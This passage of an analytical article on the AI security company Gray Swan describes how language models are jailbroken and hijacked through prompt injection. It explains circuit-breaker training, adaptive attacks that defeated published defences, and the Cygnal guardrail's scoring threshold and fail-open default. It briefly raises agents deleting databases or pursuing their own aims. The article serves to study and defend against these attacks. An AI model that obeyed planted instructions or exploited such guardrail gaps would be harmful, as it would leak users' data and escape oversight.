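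FAR.AI's leaderboard has better evidence for Kolter's view, because it shows the same model resisting harmful requests better in some fields than in others, which its size can't explain. Gemini and Grok resisted requests about biological weapons well, but were much weaker on chemical, nuclear and explosive ones. Gleave said this was partly because labs had started with biology and partly because harmful biology is easier to tell apart from harmless biology. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues also support Kolter's view. GLM-5.3 was far easier to hijack than Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though it scored 54.4% on a benchmark of hacking ability and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22.3%.

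Capability also helps attackers. Every model in the table did worse when Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker. Kolter had said in June that ordinary frontier models were very bad at attacking other models, since they often refuse, and that good attackers need special training. The Google results suggest that a strong general model can attack well too, at least without the usual safety classifiers. Labs can also train their models against strong attackers, as OpenAI has done. If a lab builds larger models without such training, its products may become easier to break each time somebody else releases a better attacker.

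### Attempts to fix the problem in training

Gray Swan's founders have worked on defences as well as attacks. In June 2024, they and several co-authors published a method called circuit breakers. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise a bad request, so an attacker can get past it by disguising the request. Circuit breakers instead target what happens inside the model when it starts to produce a harmful answer, whatever method the attacker used.

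A model represents whatever it is processing as long lists of numbers. Call these h_old(x) for the original model on text x, and h_new(x) for the model in training. The method minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_new(harmful), h_old(harmful))) + b × ‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first part pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from the original ones until the two are unrelated. The second part keeps its representations of ordinary text where they were by penalizing any movement. The weights a and b set the balance between the two parts. If the training works, a model that starts on a harmful answer can't continue it coherently, but it handles ordinary requests as before.

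Gray Swan describes circuit breakers as protecting models from strong attacks they have not seen before, without making the models less capable. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. Against most of the defences with reported attack success rates near zero, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Circuit breakers are also better suited to preventing misuse than prompt injection, because they need examples of harmful text to steer the model away from, and an injection may look entirely ordinary.

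Kolter was nonetheless more hopeful in 2025 than he had been in 2023. In *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, an invited talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Kolter (2025) argued that developers must be able to enforce their policies strictly, and he pointed to several lines of work that were making progress. One was safety pre-training, which changes the data a model first learns from so that it behaves more safely from the start. This addresses his earlier complaint that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place.

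Gleave favours the related approach of filtering dangerous material out of that early data, as OpenAI did for its open model gpt-oss. He told The Cognitive Revolution that filtering hadn't become standard because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Experiments can cost less, since FAR.AI can train a near-copy of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000. But filtering does little to prevent prompt injection either, because a hijacked agent usually doesn't need dangerous knowledge to do harm.

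Strict enforcement may have to come from how developers build the agent around the model. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program for its task before it reads anything from a stranger, so that a hostile web page can't add new steps. None of the tested attacks worked on it, with any model, but its usefulness varied. The agent completed every harmless task in one set of 48 test cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only half the harmless tasks on the software platform GitLab with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The design suits jobs whose steps are clear in advance, but an assistant that answers Kolter's email often can't know what to do until it has read the message.

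## How selling security is meant to make AI safer

Gray Swan charges AI developers for finding weaknesses in their models, and it sells other companies a guardrail to put around models that still have them. Its business therefore doesn't depend on developers making their models fully robust. A business like this could make AI safer by testing models before release, by paying for research, or by supporting standards and insurance that reward companies for lowering their risk. The evidence is strongest for testing, while the insurance is still mostly a plan.

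### From contest to guardrail

The business starts in the Arena, where labs sponsor contests and choose what to test. Gray Swan builds simulated tasks, and contestants win money by making models break the rules. One founder told Latent Space that the prize rules have to discourage contestants from hunting for trivial failures.

Some tests are too sensitive for a public contest. Kahn says labs sometimes bring models without guardrails to private arenas, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Other companies don't want the public attacking an unfinished product, but they will let about 20 people do it if Gray Swan picks them.

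Records of these attacks help train Shade, which then looks for new attacks automatically. The founders said Shade had recently beaten human contestants, though one added that this held only for a fixed time and a specific set of tasks. They also tried Shade on recordings of people using OpenClaw and found a working attack for every one.

Cygnal learns from the same records. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a guide for software that connects companies' applications to AI models, explains how it works in practice. Cygnal receives the conversation, the model's answer and any action the model wants to take through a tool. It returns a score s between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the answer more probably violates the company's written policy. The software flags the answer if

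s ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the company chooses. The guide recommends 0.5. The company can log a flagged answer, block it or replace it with a warning. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless work.

Cygnal can also check text on its way to the agent, but a planted instruction there isn't always a good reason to stop, since the agent may ignore it. One founder pointed out that nobody wants Claude Code to halt after three hours of work just because it came across a planted instruction. Stopping every time would also let anyone shut down an agent by planting one. The founder thought Cygnal should step in only if the agent's planned action broke a policy.

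If a stranger's message tells Kolter's email assistant to send out acceptance letters, and the assistant replies without sending them, nothing has gone wrong. If it prepares to attach the letters, Cygnal can block that under a rule that student records must stay inside the university. This works best when a rule clearly covers the harmful action. An instruction to mark a deadline email as read would be harder to catch, because Cygnal would have to detect that the user's request didn't call for it.

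Gray Swan announced in May 2026 that it had raised $40 million, had more than 20 customers, and had its work cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. These are the company's own figures, and its marketing sometimes exaggerates. Link wrote that more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals attack models in the Arena, but that number counts members of its Discord chat group, and only 464 people took part in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. Cygnal's product page, Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, refers to "all model system cards" rather than 11.

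### Who buys what

In February 2025, Shlegeris played a sceptical investor and asked Kolter why the big AI labs wouldn't do this work themselves. Kolter answered that labs bought Gray Swan's testing but not its defences, because they treat the reliability of their models as core technology and want to build it in house. Other companies buy defences because each means something different by "safe". For example, a customer service company doesn't want its chatbot to write code for people, even though that isn't dangerous.

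Companies usually begin by writing such rules into the model's instructions. The founders told Latent Space that this helps a little, but that a model easily loses track of which rules apply during a long, difficult task, and attackers exploit the confusion. Ordinary access controls can enforce some rules, such as which users may open a database. The founders recommend Cygnal for rules that are specific to one business but too vague for an ordinary program to check.

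Shlegeris wondered whether the labs would outcompete Gray Swan by making models better at working out what a customer wants. Kolter agreed that models would improve, but he didn't think this was the labs' top priority, and he said customers might not want to rely on one company for everything. Labs have since made their models much harder to hijack, so his answer is less convincing for hijacking than it was in 2025. It remains more convincing for company-specific rules, at least while models keep losing track of them.

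### Whether guardrails work

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff describes what he considers a typical sale. A security company runs automated attacks on a customer's AI model and gets alarming results, as it would with any current model. It then sells the customer a guardrail, which also fails against a determined attacker. Schulhoff, who runs HackAPrompt, a rival red-teaming contest, thinks guardrails mostly make customers overconfident. He recommends ordinary precautions instead, such as isolating the code an agent runs and restricting its access to data.

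He argues that a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks still leaves practically infinitely many, because he puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at 1 followed by a million zeros. This is true but doesn't settle much, since nobody can try all those prompts. A guardrail's value depends on how hard it is to find a prompt that gets past it.

Schulhoff's experimental evidence is stronger. Sellers usually test a guardrail on a fixed list of attacks designed for other systems, which makes the guardrail look better than it is. He co-wrote the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which adapted its attacks to each of twelve defences. In *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, a December 2025 Lenny's Newsletter interview, he said that human attackers had broken every defence within about 10 to 30 attempts.

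Schulhoff also has a commercial interest, because his team offers courses, private red teaming and security advice, and he gains if companies hire experts instead of buying guardrails. He doesn't discuss Cygnal specifically, either. But Gray Swan's product page offers little to counter his evidence, since it advertises the "lowest bypass rate in the industry" without giving a figure.

The founders told Latent Space that they want to give customers a better balance between usefulness and security, not a proof of security. Allowing an agent to do more makes it more useful but also more dangerous. They think a guardrail lets a company keep more of the usefulness at the same level of risk, and adds little cost because it is much smaller than the main model. They still want isolation and access controls alongside it. They said Cygnal worked well for coding agents with few plug-ins, but couldn't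 yet cover everything OpenClaw can do.

Schulhoff and the founders therefore agree on more than the title of his essay suggests. He accepts that very specific guardrails may have some use, and Cygnal works best with a specific rule about a planned action. They differ most on what customers do after buying a guardrail. In the earlier formula, expected loss is N × p × L. Suppose Cygnal halves p, the chance that an attack succeeds. If the customer then feels safe enough to give the agent powers that triple L, the average damage, the expected loss rises by half. There is little public evidence on how often customers do this.

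Businesses that use Cygnal through LiteLLM could easily overestimate their protection. If Cygnal returns an error or takes too long, LiteLLM by default records the failure and lets the request go ahead. This keeps a business running during an outage but leaves its agent without the guardrail.

### Testing models before release

The founders argue for outside testing. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," Kolter said (The Bradford Era, 2024).

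Anthropic, for example, wanted to know whether its Mythos model would stick to its task as a coding agent while reading text from strangers. Gray Swan also tests labs' safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. A lab can use the results to fix its model, then rerun the tests and compare versions. Even Schulhoff accepts this part of the business. He sees no point in red-teaming a model by itself unless you are a frontier lab, but he thinks labs should find out the worst their models can do.

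An outside tester that works with several labs may also find weaknesses that one lab's staff would miss. Models have become much more robust while Gray Swan has been testing them, though the labs' own training probably accounts for most of the improvement.

But the lab still chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides what to do about the results. Gray Swan can't stop a release. It has a reason to keep labs happy, although a tester that never found anything would soon lose its customers. A citation in a system card shows that a lab gave Gray Swan access, but not that the lab changed anything as a result.

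In *On AI Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier recommends a report arguing that benchmarks can't measure security at all. Over about 30 years, software companies moved from attacking finished products to examining code and designs, and then to standards for how developers work. Compared with that history, the Arena and Shade belong to an early stage.

### Paying for research

The founders told Latent Space that AI security was a research problem as well as a software business. One could easily infer that customers' money pays for research that makes everyone safer, but it isn't clear how much of the company's money goes to research.

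Gray Swan and its partners have published some of their work, including detailed studies of their contests. In its 2024 statement on SB 1047, Gray Swan said that promoting foundational research was one of its central goals and that it routinely released software libraries and models. Kolter is now most excited about using AI agents to study AI itself. Researchers can observe every part of a neural network and repeat any experiment on it, but they have never had enough time or people to do this thoroughly, and agents could do much of the work. When the Latent Space interviewer remarked that AI security would never be solved, one founder answered, "We will solve it by fully understanding the models."

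Gray Swan's founders said they had raised the $40 million largely to bring their existing technology to many more businesses. The attack records that make the research possible also give the company an advantage over other sellers of guardrails, so it has a reason to keep many of those records private.

Universities and labs would do much of this research anyway. Gray Swan probably adds most through the contests, which need sponsors, prize money and a large group of skilled attackers. Fredrikson told Kahn that the group would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved.

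### Standards and insurance

Insurance could make companies more careful even if they care only about money. The precedent is fire insurance. In an article on the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Fortune (2025) recounts that Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer after a series of devastating house fires. AIUC is a startup that combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Its founders have ties to AI safety. Reinsurance News reports that chief executive Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee and is on the board of the Center for AI Safety, and that co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

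In the simplest case, an insurer charges the expected loss plus a margin. Suppose an AI agent's expected loss is $500,000 a year, and a guardrail that costs $100,000 a year would halve it. If the insurer can measure the reduction, it can cut the annual premium by $250,000, saving the company $150,000 after the cost of the guardrail. Otherwise, careful and careless companies pay the same premium.

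One of Gray Swan's founders suggested that the company could measure an agent's risk with Shade or the Arena, then use Cygnal to reduce that risk if the agent was too risky to insure. The founder stressed that this was "hypothetical" and that Gray Swan shouldn't be the only provider. Regulators don't yet agree on a framework for AI compliance. But AIUC has already consulted Gray Swan and others about its standard, and it refers customers to Gray Swan.

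This looks much like the sale Schulhoff criticises, where the company that finds the problem also sells the fix. Independent auditors would help. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser explains that third-party auditors check companies against more than 50 requirements. He thinks how much weight the certificate carries will depend on how AIUC structures and governs it, and on whether the market accepts it.

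During the dispute over SB 1047, Gray Swan promised not to become "an AI compliance auditing company", but the plan brings it closer to that role. The founders now say their customers want help with compliance, though testing an agent for an insurer differs from auditing a developer under a state law.

Even with good measurements, AI would be hard to insure. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because most fires happen independently, but companies that share a model could all make claims at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, an insurer would collect enough in premiums to pay for about ten breaches a year but would need the capital to pay for a thousand. Insurance also covers only losses that somebody can claim. It could make a company more careful with customers' records, but no insurer could pay for a biological attack or a serious loss of control, so premiums would not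 reflect the full cost of either.

### What Gray Swan adds

Kolter said in 2025 that companies had "a very clear business reason" to stop attackers from hijacking their agents, which makes it hard to credit Gray Swan with progress that would probably have happened anyway. Gray Swan may have sped up some of that progress, since hijacking is central to its business but only one of many problems for a lab. Customers have often come to Gray Swan after an agent went wrong and they failed to fix it. By June 2026, the founders were seeing more companies ask for help before releasing anything.

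The company could make more of a difference where the victims aren't its customers. A bank will pay to stop a hijacked agent from leaking its records because the bank itself would suffer. But if a criminal uses a model for a cyberattack, the victims may have no connection to the lab that built the model, so the lab has less commercial reason to protect them. Testing safeguards against misuse may therefore do more for safety than selling guardrails, although both fall under AI security.

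A guardrail also enforces whatever rules its buyer writes. A hospital could use Cygnal to protect patients' records, and an airline could use it to stop a chatbot from telling passengers about refunds they are entitled to. Cygnal can't distinguish the better rule from the worse one. Enforcing a buyer's rules therefore falls short of alignment in the broad sense, which includes the interests of people other than the buyer. Kolter's own explanation of the market, that each business means something different by "safe", supports this point.

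Cygnal might still help against loss of control, though this is an inference and the founders have not argued it in detail. It can assess an action regardless of the agent's reason for taking it. A rule against erasing a production database applies whether an attacker prompted the deletion, the agent made a mistake or the agent was pursuing its own aims. But a small guardrail model may fail to recognize what a much more capable agent is doing. People also have to act on its warnings, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their agents and let the evaluation continue.

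### Kolter's two roles

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The four-person committee can halt the release of models it finds unsafe, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Kolter said the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had taken certain precautions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. He sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer.

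Kolter is also a co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, which has OpenAI as a customer. His committee may consider Gray Swan's results before a release. Gray Swan could get more work if the committee wants further testing, but delaying a product could annoy OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let Gray Swan attack their models before release, while Kolter helps oversee their competitor. None of this is evidence that he has done anything improper.

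When OpenAI appointed him in 2024, it disclosed his position at Gray Swan. It is harder to find a public statement that he steps aside when the committee discusses Gray Swan's work. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so he may do so privately.

OpenAI has been more open about some other conflicts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, apparently in response to concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee, the OpenAI Foundation announced that, as a US government adviser, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The same announcement named Kolter as the committee's chair but didn't mention Gray Swan.

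Hendrycks set a stricter precedent in 2024, when he agreed to give up his stake in Gray Swan "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He also took no equity in his other advisory jobs. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that xAI paid him $1 a year and Scale AI $12. Kolter has kept his post at Gray Swan and, as a co-founder, presumably owns part of it.

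Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that Kolter had the right background and seemed "a good choice" to run the committee. Much of that background is the research that led to Gray Swan, so OpenAI would struggle to find someone with his expertise and no commercial ties. OpenAI could address much of the concern by disclosing when he recuses himself.
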